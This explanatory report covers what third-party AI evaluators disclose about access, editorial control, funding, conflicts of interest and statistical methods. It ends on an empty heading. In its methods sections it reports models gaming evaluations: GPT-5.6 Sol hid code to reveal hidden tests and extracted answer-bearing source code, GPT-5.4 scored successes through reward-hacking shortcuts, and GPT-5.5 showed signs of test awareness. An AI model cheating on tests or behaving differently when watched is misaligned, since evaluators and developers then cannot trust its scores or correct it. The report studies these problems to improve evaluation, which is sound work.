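# Disclosure in third-party AI evaluation: methods, system access, editorial control and conflicts of interest

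## What is a third-party AI evaluation, and what does its reader need to know?

A third-party AI evaluation is an assessment of an AI system by an organisation that neither built the system nor is buying it. That organisation is called the evaluator, and the company that built the system is the developer. Developers often bring in evaluators shortly before releasing a model, to learn whether it could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and whether the protections against such uses work. The public mostly learns the results from the system card, a document the developer publishes with a new model to describe its properties and risks. A system card sometimes reports the results in a single sentence.

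Suppose a reader sees the claim "An independent evaluator found no dangerous capability." What the reader can conclude depends on how the evaluator tested the model, what access it had, who approved the wording and who paid for the evaluation.

To judge a claim that a model can't do something, a reader needs to know how the evaluator tested it. An evaluator who asked the model two hundred exam questions, once each, has learned something about its knowledge but very little about what it could do with a web browser, a code editor and several attempts. The claim deserves far more weight if the evaluator spent weeks testing the model on realistic tasks with all of these and it still failed.

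SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives a real example of how access affects a result. SecureBio is a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do in biology, and GPT-5.6 Sol is a model that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released to a limited group in June 2026. One task was to design genetic sequences that slip past the screening tools of companies that sell synthetic DNA. The version that OpenAI planned to launch refused. SecureBio also tested a version without safeguards, which are the refusal training, filters and other measures that a developer adds to keep a model from causing harm. That version set a new record by reliably finding a known but inconvenient way around one commercial screening program. An evaluator with access only to the launch version would have measured the model's willingness to do the task, not its ability, and could have written the invented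 sentence about it in good faith.

Edits to a report's wording can mislead readers even if every remaining word is true. Suppose an evaluator's draft reads, "We found no dangerous capability in four days, which was too short for our hardest tasks," and the developer asks the evaluator to drop the second half. Readers would no longer learn that the evaluator had too little time for its hardest tasks. Payment doesn't itself change any score, but readers have reason to be warier of an evaluator's many judgement calls, such as when to stop trying and whether a partial success counts as dangerous, if the evaluator hopes for another contract from the same developer.

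### Who assesses, and what they assess

A first-party assessment is a developer's test of its own model. A second-party assessment is done by a customer, such as a hospital trying out a chatbot before buying it, and a third-party assessment is done by someone who is neither the seller nor the buyer. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) reports that Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, argued for outside evaluators at an October 2024 workshop because companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves", which can bias the results. Outside evaluation cannot replace the developer's own testing, though. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations*, a US government report, cites a comment in which the Alignment Research Center accepted that developers need to evaluate internally where they cannot easily or securely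 give outsiders enough access.

The parties are less clearly separated in practice. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, counts it as third-party assessment when outside specialists design tests for a developer's internal use. OpenAI similarly counts "expert probing", in which specialists try out a model and fill in surveys that inform OpenAI's own assessment. Such help may greatly improve the testing, but the developer still draws the conclusion, so a system card that credits "external experts" has not necessarily reported an independent evaluation.

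Assessments also differ in what they measure. A capability test measures what a model can do at its best, so evaluators spend much of their effort on elicitation, which means drawing out that performance through better prompts, tools, retries or further training. TIME magazine described how researchers at METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, gave models every advantage they could think of before checking whether a model could copy itself across the internet. Failure after that much help is fairly reassuring, but without the help it may only mean that the evaluators didn't try hard enough.

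A safeguard test measures whether a model's protections hold, so the evaluator needs the model with those protections switched on. Its results can't replace those of a capability test, or the reverse. SecureBio ran both kinds of test on GPT-5.6 Sol. In the capability tests, the model outscored every human specialist on each of four knowledge benchmarks. SecureBio ran the safeguard test after the limited release. The model refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts, compared with over 90% for the best performers, and correctly answered 99% of the harmless ones.

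An evaluator who reviews a developer's own risk report may run no tests. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes re-running the developer's tests, checking whether those tests measure what the developer claims, and checking whether the safety conclusion follows from the evidence. OpenAI used a review without outside testing for gpt-oss, a model whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) anyone can download. It wanted to know whether a malicious user could retrain the model into something dangerous. Few outside organisations have the infrastructure for such experiments, so OpenAI ran them itself and had outsiders criticise the methods and results over several weeks. The Forum concedes that a reviewer who only reads about the methods will miss errors that show up only when someone runs the test.

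An audit is broader and more formal. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define it as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, to give assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets a standard. For the most advanced AI, they want auditors to have deep access to non-public information and to examine the whole company, including its security and decision-making. By that definition, they write, auditing of frontier AI does not yet exist. But they count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its own models among the first audits at the lowest of their four levels of assurance. Because the term is unsettled, readers learn little from the word "audited" in a system card unless the developer also states the criteria and evidence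 used.

### An engagement from contract to publication

The parties begin with a **contract**, which settles who pays for the evaluation and who has final approval of the text. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the company's agreements with evaluators, but doesn't name the signatories. OpenAI offers every evaluator compensation, either as direct payment or as credit towards the cost of using its models. Some decline it, and OpenAI states that no payment depends on the results. Under one clause, evaluators must submit any publication to OpenAI for written approval. The excerpts also class the terms of the agreement as confidential, so an outsider who wants to know what the evaluator agreed to must usually rely on what the parties choose to disclose.

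The reader also needs to know what **access** the evaluator had. With black-box access, the evaluator can only send inputs to the model and read its outputs. Deeper access may add a version without safeguards, the model's full reasoning text or internal documents. The developer also chooses which snapshot of the model to provide. A snapshot is a copy saved at one point in the model's development. Before GPT-4o launched in 2024, more than 100 outside testers worked with snapshots from different stages of training and safety work, according to a company account hosted by the OECD. Some of their findings may not apply to the released model. For GPT-5.6 Sol, SecureBio reported on the snapshot that OpenAI had described as representative of the launch version.

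A reader needs to know how much access the evaluator actually received, which can be less than the developer agreed to provide. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with Astra, the model OpenAI released in September 2026. SecureBio cut back its plans to fit that time, then received only four days. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard among evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more.

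During **testing**, the evaluator usually chooses the methods, within the limits of its access. SecureBio, for example, took OpenAI's suggestions on how to get the best performance out of GPT-5.6 Sol but chose its own methods. But in the campaigns that OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* describes, where outsiders try to provoke harmful behaviour, designing the campaign includes deciding the scope, the testers, the models they may use and the format of their final reports. Summaries rarely reveal how fragile the results are. The same input can produce different outputs, as Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* points out, so one run establishes little, and a result holds only for the model version and settings tested. Brundage and colleagues describe other problems, such as tight limits on how many queries an evaluator may send and model updates partway through testing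 that invalidate earlier results.

The evaluator then writes a **draft**, turning scores into a judgement about risk, and sends it to the developer for **review**, during which the two sides settle the wording. Review is uncontroversial when it corrects an evaluator's misunderstanding of the system or removes a trade secret. SecureBio lets developers identify confidential business information for removal but does not let them cut results to hide performance or unfavourable findings. OpenAI describes its review as a check on confidentiality and accuracy, but the clause it published does not limit its approval to those grounds. An evaluator's principles can therefore conflict with a developer's contract, and a reader needs to know which governed the report.

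**Publication** can mean a full report on the evaluator's website, a paragraph in the system card, both, or neither. METR, Apollo Research (which tests models for deception) and the security firm Irregular have all published their own reports on OpenAI models after the company's review. The developer writes the system card. Brundage and colleagues found that system cards sometimes mention outside evaluators only in general terms and often omit the methods. They also note that Google DeepMind frequently refers to outside assessment without naming the assessor.

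### Who the evaluators are

Specialised nonprofits do much of the work on severe risks. METR concentrates on how well models act on their own, SecureBio on biology, and Transluce on methods for examining a model's internals. Among companies, Irregular tests models' hacking ability, and large consultancies such as Accenture have begun to enter the field.

Government institutes are bigger and sometimes get deeper access. Brundage and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute has over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, while METR has between 21 and 50 staff. The UK institute's American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Public reporting on government tests is uncommon, though Brundage and colleagues single out the UK institute for sharing a relatively large amount.

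Academics mostly study models that anyone can use, so they have neither the restrictions nor the privileges of a contract with the developer. There are exceptions, such as OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing*, which invited outside safety researchers to apply to try the company's next models before release. At the 2024 workshop, Deb Raji, a researcher and auditor at Berkeley and the Mozilla Foundation, listed barriers that AI auditors face, including a lack of protection against retaliation and little standardisation of the audit process.

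### From GPT-4 to autumn 2026

Beth Barnes left OpenAI in the summer of 2022, partly because she thought a neutral outside body should develop such tests, and founded what became METR within the Alignment Research Center. OpenAI says it began giving outsiders early versions of its models with GPT-4, which it launched in March 2023. In October 2023 President Biden called on companies to share independent test results with the US government. That November, at a summit in Britain, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration that made safety testing a responsibility of the most advanced developers. Chris Painter, METR's policy director, told TIME soon afterwards that "the evals are not ready."

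The institutions that carry out third-party AI evaluations grew between 2024 and 2026. In November 2024, nine countries and the European Union set up a network of government institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES, 2026). By July 2025, OpenAI had named METR, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs and the American and British institutes as its outside testers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025). In December 2025, eight organisations, including METR, SecureBio and Transluce, founded the AI Evaluator Forum to agree on common standards. The government network completed its first guidance on best practice in the summer of 2026, according to UK AISI's (2026) report from the network's meeting in Seoul.

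That summer also gave developers more reason to want outside scrutiny, and showed that such scrutiny carries risks. OpenAI disclosed one incident in which a misconfigured test environment let models reach the internet during hacking exercises that Irregular meant to keep offline. In mid-September Anthropic announced that evaluators from Accenture would work inside the company with access like an employee's. On 29 September executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed a White House document containing a voluntary pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent checks on AI, told NPR that the field consists of only a few dozen organisations worldwide. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, said that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice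 to test a model before its release.

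## What do existing standards ask evaluators to disclose?

Evaluators of AI models have no uniform set of rules, NPR reported in September 2026, but several groups have written down what they think evaluators should disclose. A group of evaluators wrote AEF-1, developers wrote one document through the Frontier Model Forum and another at OpenAI, and the Canadian AI Safety Institute published a list of minimum disclosures. All of them agree that readers need to know how an evaluator tested a model. They differ on whether readers also need to know who paid for the test and who controlled the text, mostly because some do not address it.

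### Who wrote AEF-1 and who uses it

The standard's full title is *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) lists it as version 1, updated on 4 December 2025. AEF-1's first author, Conrad Stosz, heads governance at Transluce and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, which published the standard. His co-authors include Charles Foster of METR, and Seth Donoughe and Samira Nedungadi of SecureBio. AEF-1 covers only outside evaluators. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposed a separate standard for developers' own reports on chemical and biological tests.

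AEF-1 applies to the organisations whose staff wrote it, and those organisations also stand to gain from it. An evaluator can cite a published standard when a developer offers only three days of testing or wants a paragraph removed. It can also tell readers that a rival accepted worse terms. The Forum's members also get to define "independent", a word on which their reputations depend.

*Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum dated September 2026, cites early adoption of the standard by Transluce, METR and SecureBio. All three helped found the Forum, so their adoption is weak evidence that anyone else accepts the standard. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) provides stronger evidence, reporting that the European AI Office, the EU body that supervises general-purpose AI models, has endorsed key provisions.

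### The five provisions

SecureBio, which helped develop AEF-1, has published an account of how it fulfils each of the five provisions, but the account doesn't reproduce the standard's full wording. Joe Bak-Coleman, a critic who thinks the Forum's members are too closely tied to the AI industry, quotes some of that wording in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026). He puts the standard at around 19 pages, including a checklist that METR has filled in for its published assessments.

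The first provision covers access and resources. SecureBio asks developers for a model snapshot as close as possible to the version they will release, with the same tools, reasoning settings and safeguards. It also asks for a version without safeguards. Developers can refuse either request, so SecureBio discloses which versions it had for each test. If it thinks its access was too limited to judge a capability or safeguard, it says so in its public report. Readers can then tell whether SecureBio searched properly and found no danger or lacked the access to search properly.

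On conflicts of interest, AEF-1 both limits what an evaluator may accept and requires disclosure. Bak-Coleman quotes one clause requiring that the developer "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator" and another requiring that the evaluator has disclosed potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation. SecureBio asks companies to cover the cost of some assessments and takes no money for others, and every public report states whether the company paid. It never accepts funding that depends on the results.

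The checklist is narrower than the general duty to disclose. One of its questions is whether any evaluation staff "simultaneously work for" the developer or its direct competitors. Bak-Coleman objects that an evaluator could answer no while holding a job offer from the developer, or a week after leaving its payroll. Scientific journals usually cover a longer period; *PNAS*, for example, counts interests from the 48 months before an author submits a paper. His example is METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, in which the answer was "No" although one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job. That answer was accurate, since talks are not employment, and his complaint is that the question allows it. The general duty leaves the evaluator to decide what is relevant, but it is broad enough to cover job talks, so his objection applies more to the checklist than to the standard as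 a whole.

Under the provision on analytic autonomy, SecureBio chooses its own methods and controls the analysis, interpretation and write-up in its public reports. It doesn't control the system card, so a developer could still summarise a cautious report there in one optimistic sentence.

Under the provision on transparent methods and results, SecureBio discloses which tests it ran, the software, tools and settings it used, and the scores. It also states how long it had with the model and how any shortage of time or access probably affected its judgement of the risk. In future it will also disclose which of its tests are private, which it shares with collaborators and which are public. This matters because a developer may have trained its model on a public test, deliberately or not, in which case a high score may reflect memory more than skill.

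The last provision limits this openness to protect sensitive information. SecureBio withholds protected intellectual property and anything that could help someone cause harm, such as a working method for evading DNA screening. It decides what is too dangerous to publish by checking a reference set of requests that models should refuse, consulting people from universities, civil society and governments, or doing both. If it cuts something, it tells readers whether the cut materially affects its conclusions. Readers have to trust that judgment, but they at least know that something was cut.

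### What SecureBio adds to AEF-1

SecureBio also follows practices of its own, several of which protect its tests from the companies whose models take them. It keeps holdout sets, which are test items it shares with nobody outside the organization. It regularly compares each model's scores on these items with its scores on items that others have seen. If a model does much better on the items others have seen, it has probably been exposed to them before, and its overall score overstates its ability. SecureBio also plants canary strings in its tests, which are distinctive pieces of text that make a leak easy to find because nobody would write them by chance.

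SecureBio doesn't give developers the answer keys to its private tests, and it doesn't allow them to train on any part of its evaluations. It also gives them only overall statistics, so that they can't work out which tasks their model failed and train it on those. But readers can't tell from an overall figure whether the model failed one important task or many trivial ones. Publishing every item lets readers check more, but it makes the test less trustworthy in future because models can be trained on the published items.

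SecureBio also publishes its own report or statement alongside the developer's, to prevent anyone from taking its findings out of context. This makes up for its lack of control over the system card, because readers can compare the developer's summary with SecureBio's own text. But SecureBio promises this only for results "where public disclosure is appropriate", and it decides which results qualify.

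When SecureBio finds an error in a report or changes its mind, it publishes a correction. It also promises a dated log of changes to its principles. Without such a log, an evaluator could quietly relax a rule after a difficult negotiation, and someone reading an older report could not tell which rules had applied to it.

### What developers and governments ask for

The Frontier Model Forum's members are the developers whose models evaluators test. Its report on third-party assessments (Frontier Model Forum, 2025) describes their practices "rather than prescribed standards". According to the report, good assessments document their methods clearly, report their results in full and are open about their limitations. The report also says assessors should have expertise in the risk they are assessing and enough security to protect what a developer shows them.

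The Frontier Model Forum takes nearly the opposite position on access from SecureBio, which asks for what it needs and reports what it didn't get. The Forum wants developers to provide "only the minimum information necessary" and to protect training data and model weights. This concern is reasonable, since a leak of either could be costly or dangerous. But the Forum doesn't ask evaluators to tell readers what access they had, so a reader couldn't tell whether the minimum was enough. It also doesn't ask them to disclose who paid, who approved the text or what was removed before publication. It lists common ways of documenting and reporting assessments as future work.

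This is partly because the Forum wrote mainly about how assessments can serve developers, with recommendations that help them decide what to do next. Its members also benefit if current practice becomes the accepted norm, because they already follow it. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025), written a month later, recommended that the US standards agency include guidance on practices for advanced AI, and pointed to this report series as having documented many of them. The series' description of what companies already do could therefore help shape the standard.

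OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (29 May 2026) gives much more technical guidance. Its main recommendation is that a report should state what kind of claim the test can support. It distinguishes capability tests, safeguard tests and comparisons of models under equal conditions. Each kind needs a different harness, OpenAI's word for the prompts, tools, memory and retry rules around a model. For instance, a fixed harness allows a fair comparison between two models, but it may lack something that one of them needs to perform at its best.

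OpenAI gives the example of work by the UK AI Security Institute, which raised a model's budget in simulated network attacks from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small units of text that models read and write). This improved performance by up to 59%, and scores were still rising at the largest budget. In such a case, OpenAI wants the evaluator to describe the result as a lower bound on what the model can do.

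The playbook also covers the checks an evaluator should make before trusting a score. One is for reward hacking, in which a model gets credit through a shortcut instead of doing the task. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could handle tasks that take a person roughly 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after human reviewers found successes that came from shortcuts and METR discounted them. Other checks are for refusals, broken test questions, answers the model had already seen, and signs that the model underperformed on purpose.

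For that last problem, scores alone may not be enough. Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 in a situation where high scores might lead its developer to block its release. The model still answered correctly, which was reassuring, but its reasoning text showed at least moderate signs of test awareness in 52% of those samples and in none of the comparison samples. An evaluator without access to that text could not have reported the second finding.

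In its playbook, OpenAI proposes that future standards require a description of the claim, the test content, the system tested, the resources spent, the elicitation methods and the validity checks. These disclosures are all "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns", and OpenAI doesn't specify who decides whether a concern justifies withholding information. The playbook doesn't cover funding, conflicts of interest or control of the text, although OpenAI had already discussed payment and its own review of publications in its 2025 account of external testing. It may have left these topics out to keep the playbook technical.

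Stronger elicitation can both hurt and help OpenAI. It can reveal dangers that delay a release, so a company that cared only about quick approval would be unlikely to recommend it. It can also produce higher scores, which make the product look more capable. OpenAI asks capability evaluators to include at least a baseline run with Codex, its own coding agent, when they test its models. The company also benefits from outside testing in general, which its 2025 account describes as partly a way to build trust in its own evaluations and safeguards. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* presents the playbook as a contribution to shared standards. If those standards cover only what the playbook covers, developers will face detailed rules on test design but none on how they treat evaluators.

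*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a 2026 post from Canada's federal department for innovation and industry (ISED), proposes five minimum disclosures: the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, the limitations, and any potential conflicts of interest. ISED includes the Canadian AI Safety Institute, and the post is part of a series by the international network of government institutes. The conflicts disclosure should cover the evaluator's relationship with the system's developer or deployer, so that readers can judge whether to look for a second opinion. The post applies to every kind of evaluator, including developers testing their own models, which may be why it doesn't cover editorial control.

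The Canadian paper says evaluators should be as transparent as possible, but it allows different levels of detail for different readers. The public would get enough to understand a result, governments and other trusted bodies could see more sensitive material, and developers might need the full details of a weakness to fix it. In notes from a discussion within the same network, UK AISI had called what evaluators should share an open question. Varying the detail by reader is sensible, though it means the public must often rely on someone else having read the full version.

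Governments have interests in evaluation too. NAAIMES says it wants to "build trust and support confident adoption" of AI, and evaluations that reassure businesses serve that aim better than alarming ones. The Canadian authors are also recommending themselves when they describe members of their own network as well suited to holding secret test sets, though they may be right, since a public institute has no product to sell.

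### Where the documents agree and differ

The table compares the four documents. "Required" means an evaluator must meet the condition to follow AEF-1, which is voluntary. The AEF-1 column is based on SecureBio's account and the clauses that Bak-Coleman quotes.

| Subject | AEF-1 (as SecureBio applies it) | Frontier Model Forum report | OpenAI playbook | ISED post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Required | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended |
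| Access | Required | Silent | Recommended in part | Recommended in part |
| Editorial control | Required | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Funding | Required | Silent | Silent | Recommended in part |
| Other interests | Required | Silent | Silent | Recommended |
| Redactions | Required | Silent | Silent | Recommended in part |
| Limitations | Required | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended |

On access, OpenAI and the Canadian authors want a report to identify the system tested and its settings, but they don't ask for the number of days the evaluator had or what the developer refused to provide. The Canadian authors don't mention funding by name, although a payment from the developer is clearly part of the relationship they want evaluators to disclose. They want evaluators who withhold dangerous material to describe it in general terms, but they don't ask evaluators to report cuts that a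 developer requested. For AEF-1, the entry on editorial control means that the evaluator must keep control of its own report.

The agreement on methods and limitations is valuable because an evaluator who satisfied only OpenAI's playbook would still give readers far more information than the single sentence that some system cards contain. None of the documents calls for complete openness, since all of them acknowledge that some material has to stay private.

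The gaps tend to favour whoever wrote the document. The developers' documents contain demanding advice on how evaluators should test, but nothing that would oblige a developer to disclose a payment or a deleted finding to readers. AEF-1 is strict about developers' control over evaluators but, if Bak-Coleman is right, less strict about the evaluators' own careers and donors. I wouldn't infer bad faith from this pattern, because people notice the problems they meet at work, such as missing testing time for evaluators or reports that used a poor harness for developers. But rules written by any one of these groups would probably leave out the problems that group doesn't notice.

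### Why none of them enforces itself

An evaluator can adopt AEF-1 on its own, but it can't make a developer cooperate. SecureBio had already adopted the standard when it got only four days with Astra, as NPR reported. An adopter can report the shortfall, decline the work or say that the evidence doesn't support a conclusion. Any of these could annoy the developer, which decides whether to invite the evaluator back.

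Developers have more power to get their preferences followed. OpenAI's playbook isn't binding, but OpenAI can require evaluators to use it as a condition of early access. The Frontier Model Forum says it isn't trying to prescribe standards, and the Canadian standards are only a proposal.

Outsiders can check published disclosures. Bak-Coleman could criticise METR's answer on employment because METR had put its completed checklist online. But this checking depends on volunteers with time to read the disclosures closely, and it happens after the result has influenced people.

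The AI Evaluator Forum doesn't regard voluntary adoption as enough. The signatories of its September letter wrote that conditions like those in AEF-1 should be "increasingly standardized, codified, and enforced". California moved in that direction the same month, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law on standards for independent verification organisations and another creating a registry of evaluators, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

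## What must a report say about its methods?

All disclosure standards for AI evaluations call for evaluators to describe their methods. ISED uses the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. To interpret that score, a reader needs to know whether the model had one attempt at each question or fifty, whether a person or another AI model marked the answers, and whether the evaluator dropped any questions.

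### The question and the test

Evaluators should first state the question they wanted to answer, because readers may otherwise apply a good result to a question it doesn't settle. ISED distinguishes between a test that gives the model a single trial and one that imitates a user who asks for the same thing in hundreds of different ways. If a model complies with 1% of harmful requests, that is fairly reassuring about someone who asks once out of curiosity. But if each rephrasing has an independent 1% chance of working, someone who tries 300 of them will succeed at least once about 95% of the time.

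*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, by government institutes in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, asks evaluators to define exactly which ability they want to measure and to say what they left out. Evaluators also need to describe the test questions, including their age. ISED points out that a general-knowledge test might ask who the current prime minister of Canada is. A model whose training ended before a change of government would get that wrong regardless of its ability to reason.

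Even the name of a test can mislead readers about which problems a model was given. MATH, for example, is a family of mathematics benchmarks (fixed sets of test items with a scoring method). *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) traces the claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on MATH to a result that the company Artificial Analysis reported for the advanced problems in one version, MATH-500. Another evaluator's "MATH score" may come from different problems, and in that case comparing the two scores would not show which model is better at mathematics.

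### The model, its settings and its prompts

If a report doesn't give the exact version of the model it tested, readers may take a result from an old or weak version as a fact about AI in general. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers represent AI capabilities, proposes that editors reject a paper without review unless it states the version tested, describes the model's capability in a way that fits its tier, and, if the model has a reasoning mode, says whether it was on. Meeting these requirements would add only about two sentences to a typical methods section.

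Results also depend on the model's settings. Models usually do better with more reasoning effort, which is the amount of work they do before answering. The company that runs the model for the evaluator can also affect the result, for instance by compressing the model's weights to save money or limiting how much text it can take in. An evaluator who doesn't notice this will report the resulting drop in performance as a weakness of the model. NAAIMES therefore advises evaluators to compare a small early run with the developer's published scores and investigate any large gap. It also advises them to state whether the safeguards were on.

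Evaluators often need to try several prompts before a model does a task as intended. This is legitimate, but reporting the best score without mentioning the others can mislead readers. Suppose fifteen prompts work equally well, each with a long-run success rate of 80%. On 100 questions, each prompt's score would typically vary by about four points through luck. If that luck were independent across prompts, the best of the fifteen would score about 87% on average, with the extra seven points due entirely to luck. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) uses a similar case of fifteen prompts to explain why researchers should disclose how many versions and models they tried.

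NAAIMES recommends a stronger protection, choosing prompts on one set of questions and reporting results on another. It calls failing to separate the two sets one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a starting point, it suggests two to five items for early exploration, 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. With that split, only 20 to 30 of ISED's 100 questions would count towards the final score, which would make it much less precise. NAAIMES calls the percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute number of items usually matters more.

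### Attempts and chance

A model's score can depend heavily on how many attempts it gets and how they are counted. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving each task on any one attempt, and the evaluator allows five independent attempts. The average success rate is 10%. If a single success is enough, a rule that evaluators call pass@5, the model scores about 41%. If it has to succeed on most of the five attempts, it scores less than 1%. Any of these figures can be the right one to report, depending on how the model will be used. Pass@5 is suited to assessing criminal misuse, because a criminal can keep trying until something works. A hospital needs the right answer nearly every time, so a stricter rule is more relevant there.

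More questions also make a score more precise. An evaluator's 100 questions are a sample of all the similar questions possible, and a different hundred would have produced a somewhat different score. ISED gives a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89% for the model that scored 83, which is roughly the range of underlying success rates reasonably consistent with that score.

The width of the interval depends on the standard error, which measures how far a score typically differs from the underlying rate by chance. For a success rate p on n questions, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). With p = 0.83 and n = 100, it is about 3.8 percentage points. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, which gives 76% to 90%. The Wilson method, which works better for scores near 0% or 100%, gives ISED's figures.

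Suppose a rival model scores 87. Its interval runs from about 79% to 92%, which overlaps heavily with the first model's, and ISED concludes that there may be no statistical reason to think the rival is better. That is correct here, but overlap is a crude test because two intervals can overlap slightly even when the difference is statistically significant. Calculating an interval for the difference itself is safer. If the two models answered separate sets of 100 questions, the rival could be anywhere from about 6 points worse to 14 points better.

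If both models answered the same questions, the evaluator can compare them question by question. The evidence is weak even in the rival's best case, where it solved the same 83 questions and four more. If two equally good models got different results on four questions, the same model would solve all four about one time in eight. If the models answered separate sets, each would need a little over 600 questions at the same success rates before the interval for the difference excluded zero. An evaluator can do this calculation, called a power analysis, before running the test, and NAAIMES recommends it.

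The same reasoning applies when a test finds nothing. Suppose an evaluator sends a model 300 harmful prompts and gets no harmful answers. At 95% confidence, the evaluator can rule out only a failure rate above about 1% on prompts like these, and a 1% rate was enough for the persistent user in the earlier example to succeed. If the 300 prompts cover ten kinds of harm, with 30 prompts each, the evaluator can rule out only rates above about 10% for any one kind. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends that evaluators report the claim their data support for each category, instead of the raw observation. "We found no harmful answers" would become "the failure rate for biological weapons is probably below 10% on prompts of this kind."

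### Errors that more questions don't fix

A confidence interval accounts only for chance variation in which questions were sampled. An evaluator who grades the answers badly can ask ten thousand questions and still get a narrow interval around the wrong score.

One example is METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, published on 26 June (METR, 2026), which aimed to estimate the model's 50% time horizon on software tasks. This is the length of the tasks that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a person would need for them. It is not how long the model can keep running (eWEEK, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026).

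GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests that would grade its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR then calculated the time horizon in three ways:

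| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

Each treatment is defensible. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure reflects that the model didn't do the task as set, but the estimate could be too low because the model might have succeeded without cheating if it had tried. Counting it as a success credits the model with an ability to find loopholes, which may be worrying but isn't what METR set out to measure. Discarding the attempts avoids that choice, but it left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, only five of METR's 228 tasks run to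 16 hours or more, so decisions about a few attempts can change the estimate substantially.

The rule for scoring cheating even determines whether GPT-5.6 Sol ranks above or below Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model from Anthropic that had a time horizon of at least 16 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon is somewhat below that under METR's standard rule and far above it if cheating counts as success.

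METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It based its conclusion that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. If METR had published only "11.3 hours", the figure would have been correct under a sensible rule, but readers would not have known how fragile it was or that METR's judgement about risk depended on other evidence. METR also believes that the prompts and the exact wording of the task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, which is another reason to disclose them.

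Evaluators increasingly use one AI model to mark another's answers, because people are too slow and expensive to mark thousands of them. ISED warns that this can bias every result in the same direction. If an automated judge mistakes one refusal in ten for a harmful answer, a model that refused all 100 dangerous requests will appear to have answered ten of them, and asking another 900 questions won't correct the error. Spot checks by people can catch this, but readers need to know how many answers the reviewers read, how they picked them and how often they disagreed with the judge. NAAIMES says evaluators should compare the judge's scores with people's on a representative sample, and ISED says they should disclose the judge's version and instructions.

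An evaluator who relies on human checks should say whether the reviewers were, for example, trained biologists or crowd workers, because agreement with an unqualified reviewer is weak support for an automated score. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) used 20 criteria to examine how more than 1,800 papers reported studies in which people judged AI output. It found widespread gaps, including in the descriptions of what people were judging and who the judges were.

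Exclusions can be just as misleading. Suppose an evaluator starts with 120 questions, removes 20 that the model failed, apparently because of software errors, and reports 83 out of 100. If the errors were the model's fault, its success rate was 83 out of 120, or 69%. Removing broken questions makes the score a better measure of ability, but the evaluator should report how many were removed and why, and ideally give the score both ways, as METR did with the cheating attempts.

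Finally, evaluators should say where they think the result stops applying. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, told NPR that it is very hard to make sure results mean much outside the specific settings of the test. A model may also behave differently when something in the prompt suggests a test. If the model's output mentions a possible test, NAAIMES wants evaluators to report this next to the score and discuss how it might affect the result. Evaluators can't rule out this effect when the output doesn't mention a test, because a model can recognise one without mentioning it.

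### How much evaluators disclose in practice

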